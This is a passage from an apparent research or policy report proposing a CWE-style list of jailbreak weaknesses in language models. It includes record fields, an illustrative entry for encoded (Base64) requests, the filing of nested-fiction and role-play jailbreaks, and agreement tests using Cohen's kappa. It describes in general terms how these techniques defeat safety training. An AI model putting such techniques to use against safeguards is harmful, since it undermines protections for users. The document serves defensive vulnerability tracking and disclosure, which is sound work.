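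The classification is the weakest part of the record. It gives one short tactic six labels: fictionalizing, re-storying, goal hijacking, stratagems, meta prompting and perspective shifting. Some of these overlap, and "stratagems", defined as clever tactics to deceive the model, could apply to almost any jailbreak. Another researcher might well choose different labels for the same tactic. The record also gives the security boundary as "Prompt Injection", though the attacker here is the user.

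### What a label would add at each step

Labels could help reviewers merge duplicate reports. At a July 2026 forum on flaws found with AI, held by the CVE Program (2026), participants complained of repeated reports, and some had seen the number of reports rise tenfold or more. They identified checking and sorting as the main bottleneck. With a label, a reviewer has fewer old reports to compare with each new one. If the 2,521 attacks that Iyer and colleagues counted were spread evenly over the 17 leaves of Jailbreak 0.7, a reviewer would compare each new report with about 150 others instead of 2,521.

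But labellers don't always agree. If they choose the same label about 70% of the time, as they probably did with Iyer and colleagues' finest labels, a reviewer who searched only the assigned class would miss around three in ten duplicates. Automated labelling probably wouldn't remove the problem. At the same forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported that language models are better at detecting vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE entry, and may choose the wrong entry within the right family. That suggests reviewers could have a model propose a few likely classes, then search all of them.

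Two reports can also share a label without being duplicates. The two MOVEit flaws both involved SQL injection in the same application, yet each needed its own fix. For jailbreaks, the better check is to run the new prompts on a system that already has the fix for the old ones. The label can help the developer choose which fix to test. If the new prompts worked before that fix and fail after it, the developer has nothing further to repair.

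Class labels would be of limited help in notifying other vendors. For Inception, anyone could find the vulnerable products without a label by trying nearly the same wording on each. A label becomes useful when the original wording fails on another company's model but a variant would work. FLARE-AI might miss that company because it chooses recipients from the products a finder names. With class labels, it could also suggest vendors whose products had been vulnerable to other jailbreaks in the class.

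The strongest case for labels is probably that they would make it easier to share descriptions of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. An agreed set of classes would make that permission much easier to write into a contract. A researcher could publish that a jailbreak of a given class had worked on a given model and subject, and both sides would know in advance that the statement was allowed.

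How much a reader learns from such a statement depends on the list of classes. Another developer would learn nothing new from "role-play", but would know what to test from "the model stops refusing once a harmful answer has begun", and could write its own test prompts. To build a fix, the developer would still need an example as well as a label. The best defence that Peng and colleagues tested needed at least one working prompt from each attack to imitate. Vendors therefore need a private channel for sharing prompts as well as public names for the classes. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, who include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement.

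Labels are needed more for counting recurring weaknesses than for any other step. An identifier is enough to track one jailbreak through successive models. Another 0DIN record, for example, lists a single jailbreak against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash. But measuring whether a developer keeps making the same kind of mistake, as the Android figures do for memory safety, requires grouping different jailbreaks.

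However, comparing developers by their number of jailbreak reports would be misleading. A developer that accepts no reports would look safer than one that pays for them, and confidentiality agreements would hide many of the reports that other developers receive. Software has a milder form of this problem, since a company that looks hard for its own flaws and publishes them will have more CVE records. It would be fairer to run the same set of jailbreak variants from each class on every company's new models and publish the success rates. This would also avoid relying on companies to label their own failures.

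### How labels could do harm

If a public label shows that a current product has an unrepaired weakness of a certain class, it might help attackers choose which kind of prompt to try first. Software vendors mostly avoid this problem by publishing after the fix, but some jailbreaks have no near-term fix, so there may be no safe date to publish. Longpre and colleagues also worry that a central store of flaw reports would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not keeping the reports.

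For most jailbreaks, publishing the weakness class probably adds little risk. Researchers have published hundreds of techniques, and many finders post working prompts on social media. CERT/CC's advisories already describe the methods in more detail than a class label would. The risk is greater for an unpublished class, because the description alone could save an attacker months of work. Vendors could keep the entry for such a class among themselves until they had a defence, and records of known classes could omit the names of vulnerable products until the agreed delay had passed.

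The other danger is that a vendor uses the label to dismiss reports. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate its present AI programme, deny rewards for "issues that we already know about". This rule is reasonable when "issue" means a single bug. If "issue" came to mean a whole class, a vendor could reject every new role-play jailbreak as already known, because role-play has been a known technique for years. DeepSeek came close to this, without any formal list of classes, when it described Inception as a "traditional" jailbreak.

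In software, each vulnerability has its own identifier as well as a class, so a vendor can't reject a report of a new SQL injection flaw just because it already knows about the class, CWE-89. A jailbreak list would also need an identifier for each jailbreak as well as a class, and a rule that a vendor may close a report as a duplicate only if the earlier fix stops the new prompts. If the fix doesn't stop them, the shared class shows that the vendor didn't fix the whole class.

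Some vendors may resist labels for that reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that keeping a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A report labelled with a recognised class would presumably help a plaintiff more than an unsorted email, since it would show that the company knew about the kind of weakness, not just one odd prompt. Developers who fear this have a reason to keep jailbreak reports informal, and they are unlikely to adopt a shared list unless customers, regulators or competitors give them a stronger reason.

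## What an entry for a jailbreak weakness would have to contain

If a list had only classes of weakness, a vendor could dismiss a new jailbreak as a known problem, so each jailbreak needs its own record, separate from the entry for the weakness behind it. MITRE has spent twenty years learning which rules keep such records usable. Most of those rules would work for jailbreaks, but CWE has no place for test results, which matter more for models than for ordinary software.

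### Four linked records

| Record | What it holds | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The property of the system that makes the jailbreak possible | When researchers learn more about the cause |
| Technique | What the attacker does | When someone invents a new technique |
| Instance | One jailbreak, with its prompts and the model versions on which it worked | When someone retests it |
| Severity | A dated rating of one instance, with the separate scores | When the jailbreak becomes public or ordinary tools catch up |

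Each instance links to its techniques, weaknesses and severity ratings, so a reviewer can correct one link without changing the others. If an experiment shows that someone named the wrong cause for a role-play attack, the reviewer changes the link to the weakness, and the counts of role-play attacks stay the same. Vendors can keep the prompts private and publish everything else.

Some jailbreaks use no technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* has a "No Technique" category for cases where people completed a jailbreak task simply by asking. A list of techniques gives no further information about these cases, but the model still had a weakness that an entry should record.

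### The fields of a weakness entry

The first field is an identifier that keeps its meaning, so that old records stay correct. MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2026) requires each CWE number to stay the same for the lifetime of its entry and forbids reusing it afterwards. The number also shouldn't depend on where the entry sits in the tree. In 2007, MITRE considered giving the variants of an entry numbers like 12.4, but its draft *Managing Node Restructuring in CWE* warns that such numbers could be misread and would be hard to maintain if the variants moved. People had not widely adopted similar numbering for CVE.

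The name and definition should describe a property of the system, because an entry named after a technique only repeats the technique record. MITRE tells its editors to avoid naming the attack or its consequences. CWE-300, once named after the "Man-in-the-middle" attack, is now "Channel Accessible by Non-Endpoint". In version 5.0, MITRE also removed "Cross-site Scripting" from the name of CWE-79, though CWE-352 is still "Cross-Site Request Forgery". People will keep searching for the attack names, so an entry should list them as alternate terms. MITRE's (2026) draft test file for the new CWE format marks one such term as "Attack-Focused".

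The next field names the component at fault, so that a report reaches the people who can repair it. The component could be the trained model, a safety classifier, the handling of the conversation (how the product stores earlier turns and marks who wrote them) or the rest of the product. CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, has no such field. CIRCL's copy of the entry lists five stages of development at which the weakness can arise, and its notes cover both application design and model training, so a developer can't tell from the CWE-1427 label whether to rewrite the application or retrain the model. If nobody has checked which component failed, the value should be "unknown".

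A membership rule turns the definition into checks that a labeller can carry out. MITRE recalls that many people took turns maintaining CWE in its early years. Their classifications were inconsistent, which led to labelling errors and made it easier to add the same weakness twice.

Next comes the evidence for the cause, with a stated level of confidence. Without this field, a guess can become accepted fact as people copy it from one record to the next. Three levels are probably enough:

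- "Suspected" means that someone has only read the prompt.
- "Supported" means that the jailbreak passed the checks in the membership rule.
- "Confirmed" means that someone changed the supposed cause and the jailbreak stopped working, while unrelated jailbreaks and harmless requests were mostly unaffected.

A weakness entry should list the other weaknesses that can cause it or result from it, and the record of each jailbreak should give the actual order. MITRE notes that the same weakness can come first in one vulnerability and result from another weakness elsewhere, and it marks CWE-1427 as capable of both. If an attacker asks the model to open its reply agreeably, for example, the record would list competing objectives first and shallow safety training second.

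The entry also needs a test set, or a program that generates variants, so that a developer can't choose easy variants after building a fix. While building its taxonomy, MLCommons found that one mechanism can take many surface forms. It recommends several variants per category and a documented rule for selecting them. CWE has fields for examples of vulnerable code and for detection methods, but none for a set of test inputs.

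A list of tested mitigations saves developers from repeating failed repairs. MITRE's scale runs from "High", for a mitigation that frequently eliminates the weakness entirely, down to "Discouraged Common Practice", for one that people often try although it is known to be ineffective or risky. CWE-1427 rates sanitising user input as "High" but cites no test, and that rating is hard to reconcile with David C's argument that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Each rating in a jailbreak list should link to a test result, and a mitigation without one should remain unrated.

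An entry would also need usage notes, as in CWE, so that labellers know when to choose a different entry. These notes can go out of date. In April 2025, MITRE's *CWE-1426* still recommended CWE-77, command injection, for most prompt injections, although MITRE had published CWE-1427, which specifically covers prompt injection, five months earlier. Version 5.0 lets MITRE put a date and version on its general notes, and a jailbreak list should date its usage notes too.

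The last field lists the model versions tested, with the date of each one's latest test. CWE-1427 advises developers to run each test several times, and to test again whenever they change the model or its weights, but it has no field for the results. Testers should also record which safeguards were running.

### An illustrative entry

The entry below is the author's own illustration, and no organisation has adopted it. "JW" stands for "jailbreak weakness".

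| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | JW-1 |
| Name | Safety training that does not carry over to a form of input the model understands |
| Definition | The model can carry out requests in a certain form, but refuses harmful requests less reliably in that form than in plain text. A form is a way of writing or displaying a request that someone can convert back to plain text without changing its content. |
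| Alternate terms | Encoding attack (attack-focused); mismatched generalisation (a broader idea) |
| Component | Trained model |
| Membership rule | The three checks listed below |
| Evidence | Wei and colleagues' tests of Base64 in 2023 |
| Confidence | Supported |
| Possible links | Can lead to a failure of an output classifier, if the answer uses the same form |
| Test set | A program converts matched harmful and harmless requests into ten forms. The people building a fix see five of them. |
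| Mitigations | Safety training in more forms: unrated. Converting input to plain text before a classifier checks it: unrated, and leaves the model unchanged. Blocking the reported text: discouraged. |
| Usage notes | Don't use this entry for fiction, role-play or persuasion, or if only a classifier failed. The presence of an encoding is not enough. |
| Versions tested | GPT-4 and Claude v1.3: present (2023). GPT-3.5 Turbo: could not read Base64 reliably (2023). |

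A jailbreak belongs under JW-1 if it passes three checks:

1. The model usually refuses the request in plain text.
2. It gives a harmful answer much more often when the same request is in the other form.
3. It can carry out harmless requests in that form.

Outsiders can run all three checks on a closed model, but they may not be able to tell whether the model or a classifier produced the refusal in the first check. If a classifier produced it and couldn't read the other form, the jailbreak needs a different entry, because retraining the model wouldn't fix the classifier.

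To raise the confidence to "confirmed", a developer would have to add safety training in some forms and then test the model in others. If the model began refusing again only in the forms used for training, JW-1 would be little more than a label for a list of encodings, as the sceptics expect.

### Filing two jailbreaks

The first jailbreak is an encoded request, like those Wei and colleagues tested. The second is a nested fiction, in which the attacker sets one story inside another and places the harmful request in the innermost one.

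| | Encoded request | Nested fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Encoding | Role-play and fiction |
| Does the model refuse the plain request? | Usually | Usually |
| Can someone convert the prompt to plain text without changing its content? | Yes | No, it is already plain text |
| Weakness | JW-1, supported | Unknown cause |
| Severity | Rated separately | Rated separately |

The encoded request fits, because GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 almost never answered the plain requests but answered about a third of the Base64 versions. Both models must have been able to read Base64, since their answers were on topic.

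The cause is unconfirmed for two reasons. The prompts also asked for the answer in Base64, so the form of the output changed along with the form of the input. And decoding may have distracted the model from the harm, an explanation that Zhou and colleagues call attention dilution. A tester could check for distraction by giving the model a harmful request in plain text along with a harmless passage to decode. If the model still refused, distraction alone would be a less likely explanation.

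The nested fiction does not belong under JW-1 because it is already ordinary prose, with no other form to convert, and removing the stories would change what the attacker asked for. Safety training may have included few nested stories, but that alone does not qualify them for JW-1. The entry is restricted to convertible forms because every jailbreak is an input for which safety training failed to produce a refusal, so without the restriction every jailbreak would belong there.

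The nested fiction might belong under another entry, such as competing objectives or a weak link between recognising harm and refusing. The evidence doesn't yet favour either. Strengthening that link made a nested-fiction attack much less successful in Chua and colleagues' tests, but so did ordinary refusal training. Chowdhury and colleagues found at least two separate influences within role-play prompts, so this jailbreak may need more than one entry. A labeller should choose "unknown cause" for now and list the candidate entries.

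"Unknown cause" should have two versions, one for jailbreaks that nobody has tested and one for those that people have tested without finding an entry that fits. Only the second is good evidence that the list is missing an entry.

### Splitting, merging and retiring entries

Maintainers should split an entry when fixes repeatedly work on one part of it but not the rest. Suppose extra training on a few ciphers restores refusals for every cipher, but never for rare languages. The maintainers should keep JW-1 as a parent and add two narrower entries with new numbers. Old records labelled JW-1 would then be less specific than they could be, but still correct. If they instead narrowed JW-1 to ciphers, every old record about a rare language would be mislabelled.

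According to OpenCVE's *Weaknesses*, a page that reproduces CWE's text, MITRE retired the entry CWE-249 because its name was confusing and it had accidentally combined several weaknesses. Most of the entry's content went to CWE-785.

The case for merging two entries is strongest when, on several models, a fix designed for either one also stops new members of the other. One model isn't enough, since Chowdhury and colleagues found that an edit that worked well on Gemma did nothing for Qwen3-14B. After a merge, the older number should stay in use, and the newer one should point to it. MITRE retired CWE-592, "Authentication Bypass Issues", in this way because CWE-287 already covered the same ideas.

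Some entries turn out to describe an example of a weakness rather than the weakness itself. CWE-71 was about ".DS_Store", a file that Apple computers create. It joined the list in July 2006, and MITRE did not retire it until November 2017, after deciding that it was one observed example of a more general weakness, CWE-62. An entry called "Base64" would have the same fault. A jailbreak list would probably end up with many such entries, because people who find jailbreaks usually know the technique before anyone knows the cause.

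A jailbreak list should keep its retired entries. MITRE's list of deprecated entries, *CWE VIEW*, still has pages for 67 of them: 28 weaknesses, 35 groupings and 4 views. Someone who finds an old label can read there why MITRE dropped it. Some pages, such as those for CWE-71 and CWE-592, also name a replacement, and a jailbreak list should do the same whenever a suitable entry exists. MITRE uses "deprecated" for entries that were duplicates or mistakes, and "obsolete" for those that are valid but no longer relevant.

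All of these changes create work for the people who use the list. When MITRE released version 5.0 in a new format, it also released version 4.21 for tools that could read only the old one. The maintainers of a jailbreak list should likewise publish changes in numbered versions, and each record should include the number of the version the labeller used.

### When a model loses or regains a weakness

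The entry remains even when a new model no longer has the weakness, because other models may still have it. The tester adds a dated line for that model with the result "not found", the number of trials and the version of the test set. "Fixed" would be too strong, because a clean result only puts an upper limit on how often the jailbreak could still succeed.

A third result, "cannot process this form", is needed for models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which resisted Base64 mostly because it couldn't read it. If the record had listed that model as free of JW-1, a developer might have assumed that its safety training covered encodings. A more capable successor could then gain the weakness even if nobody had damaged the safeguards.

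Suppose a model has JW-1 in March, and in June the vendor adds a classifier that decodes Base64. The jailbreak stops working, but the model itself may not have changed. The vendor should test the model again with the classifier switched off. If the jailbreak works, JW-1 remains "present" for the model, and the instance is recorded as blocked by the classifier. In November the vendor releases a new model without that classifier, and the jailbreak works again.

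The tester should reopen the old instance if the prompts are the same, or create a new one if they differ, and link it to JW-1 in either case. The vendor can then see from the June entry which safeguard to restore. If the tester assigned a new weakness number, the returning weakness would look like a new problem, and the vendor might search again for a cause it had already found.

### Acceptance tests

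Before anyone adopts a list, independent labellers should try to apply it to new jailbreaks. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because people who use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this with two labellers:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed share of cases on which they agree. *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label.

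Suppose two people label 100 jailbreaks as either JW-1 or "unknown cause", and each chooses JW-1 ten times. They both choose JW-1 for 2 jailbreaks and "unknown cause" for 82, so they agree on 84%. By chance, both would choose JW-1 for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of jailbreaks and "unknown cause" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82%.

κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

This is barely better than chance. If each person had instead used each label 50 times and they had still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.68. Correcting for chance matters for jailbreaks because "unknown cause" will probably be the most common label for some time.

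*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology behind FAR.AI's ranking, describes a procedure worth copying. Five experts first labelled the same ten answers separately, discussed their disagreements and improved the instructions. They then labelled 600 answers, and a second person labelled a further 20% of the sample to measure agreement, which gave a κ of 0.80. In *JailMeter* (2026), three people labelled 100 answers and reached 0.86 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for more than two labellers. But both groups were judging whether a jailbreak had succeeded. Agreement about causes will probably be lower, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a level that entries should be expected to reach.

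A list should also publish κ for each entry. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, six language models sorted prompts by the kind of cyberattack requested, and their overall κ was only 0.053. The paper attributes this partly to the large number of categories. Narrow categories such as phishing and password cracking reached at least 0.60, which it calls substantial agreement, while "malware" reached 0.37. A new list could start by marking any entry below 0.60 as a draft. Agreement doesn't make a label correct, though, since two people may both choose JW-1 just because they noticed Base64.

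The second test is the share of reports left unclassified. Labellers can lower this share by guessing or by putting everything in a broad entry, so the list should include it alongside κ, with a separate count of very broad labels. A high share at the start is acceptable if most of those jailbreaks are untested. If the share of tested jailbreaks that fit no entry stays high after several rounds of new entries, that is a bad sign.

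The third test is whether a fix works better on new jailbreaks in its own class than on those in other classes. For each fix, testers measure how much it cuts the success rate in both groups. If a fix for JW-1 cut success rates by an average of 80% within the class and 20% outside it, the gap would be 60 percentage points. If it cut them by 75% outside the class, the fix might still be useful, but it would be poor evidence that JW-1 is a distinct class.

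The new members should use different techniques from the examples used to build the fix. For JW-1, a fix built from ciphers should be tested on rare languages and text inside images, because a classification by technique could also pass a test made up only of ciphers. An entry for shallow safety training would already have some results of this kind, since the retraining by Qi and colleagues also weakened attacks unlike its training examples. To complete the test, someone would have to measure how much the same retraining affects attacks outside the class, such as encoded requests.

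Testers also need enough jailbreaks to rule out luck. With two classes and three new jailbreaks in each, there are 20 ways to divide the six between the classes, so even if the labels meant nothing, the labellers' division would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest gap. With five in each class, the chance falls to 1 in 252. The jailbreaks have to be separate, because a hundred rewordings of one prompt would count as little more than one jailbreak.
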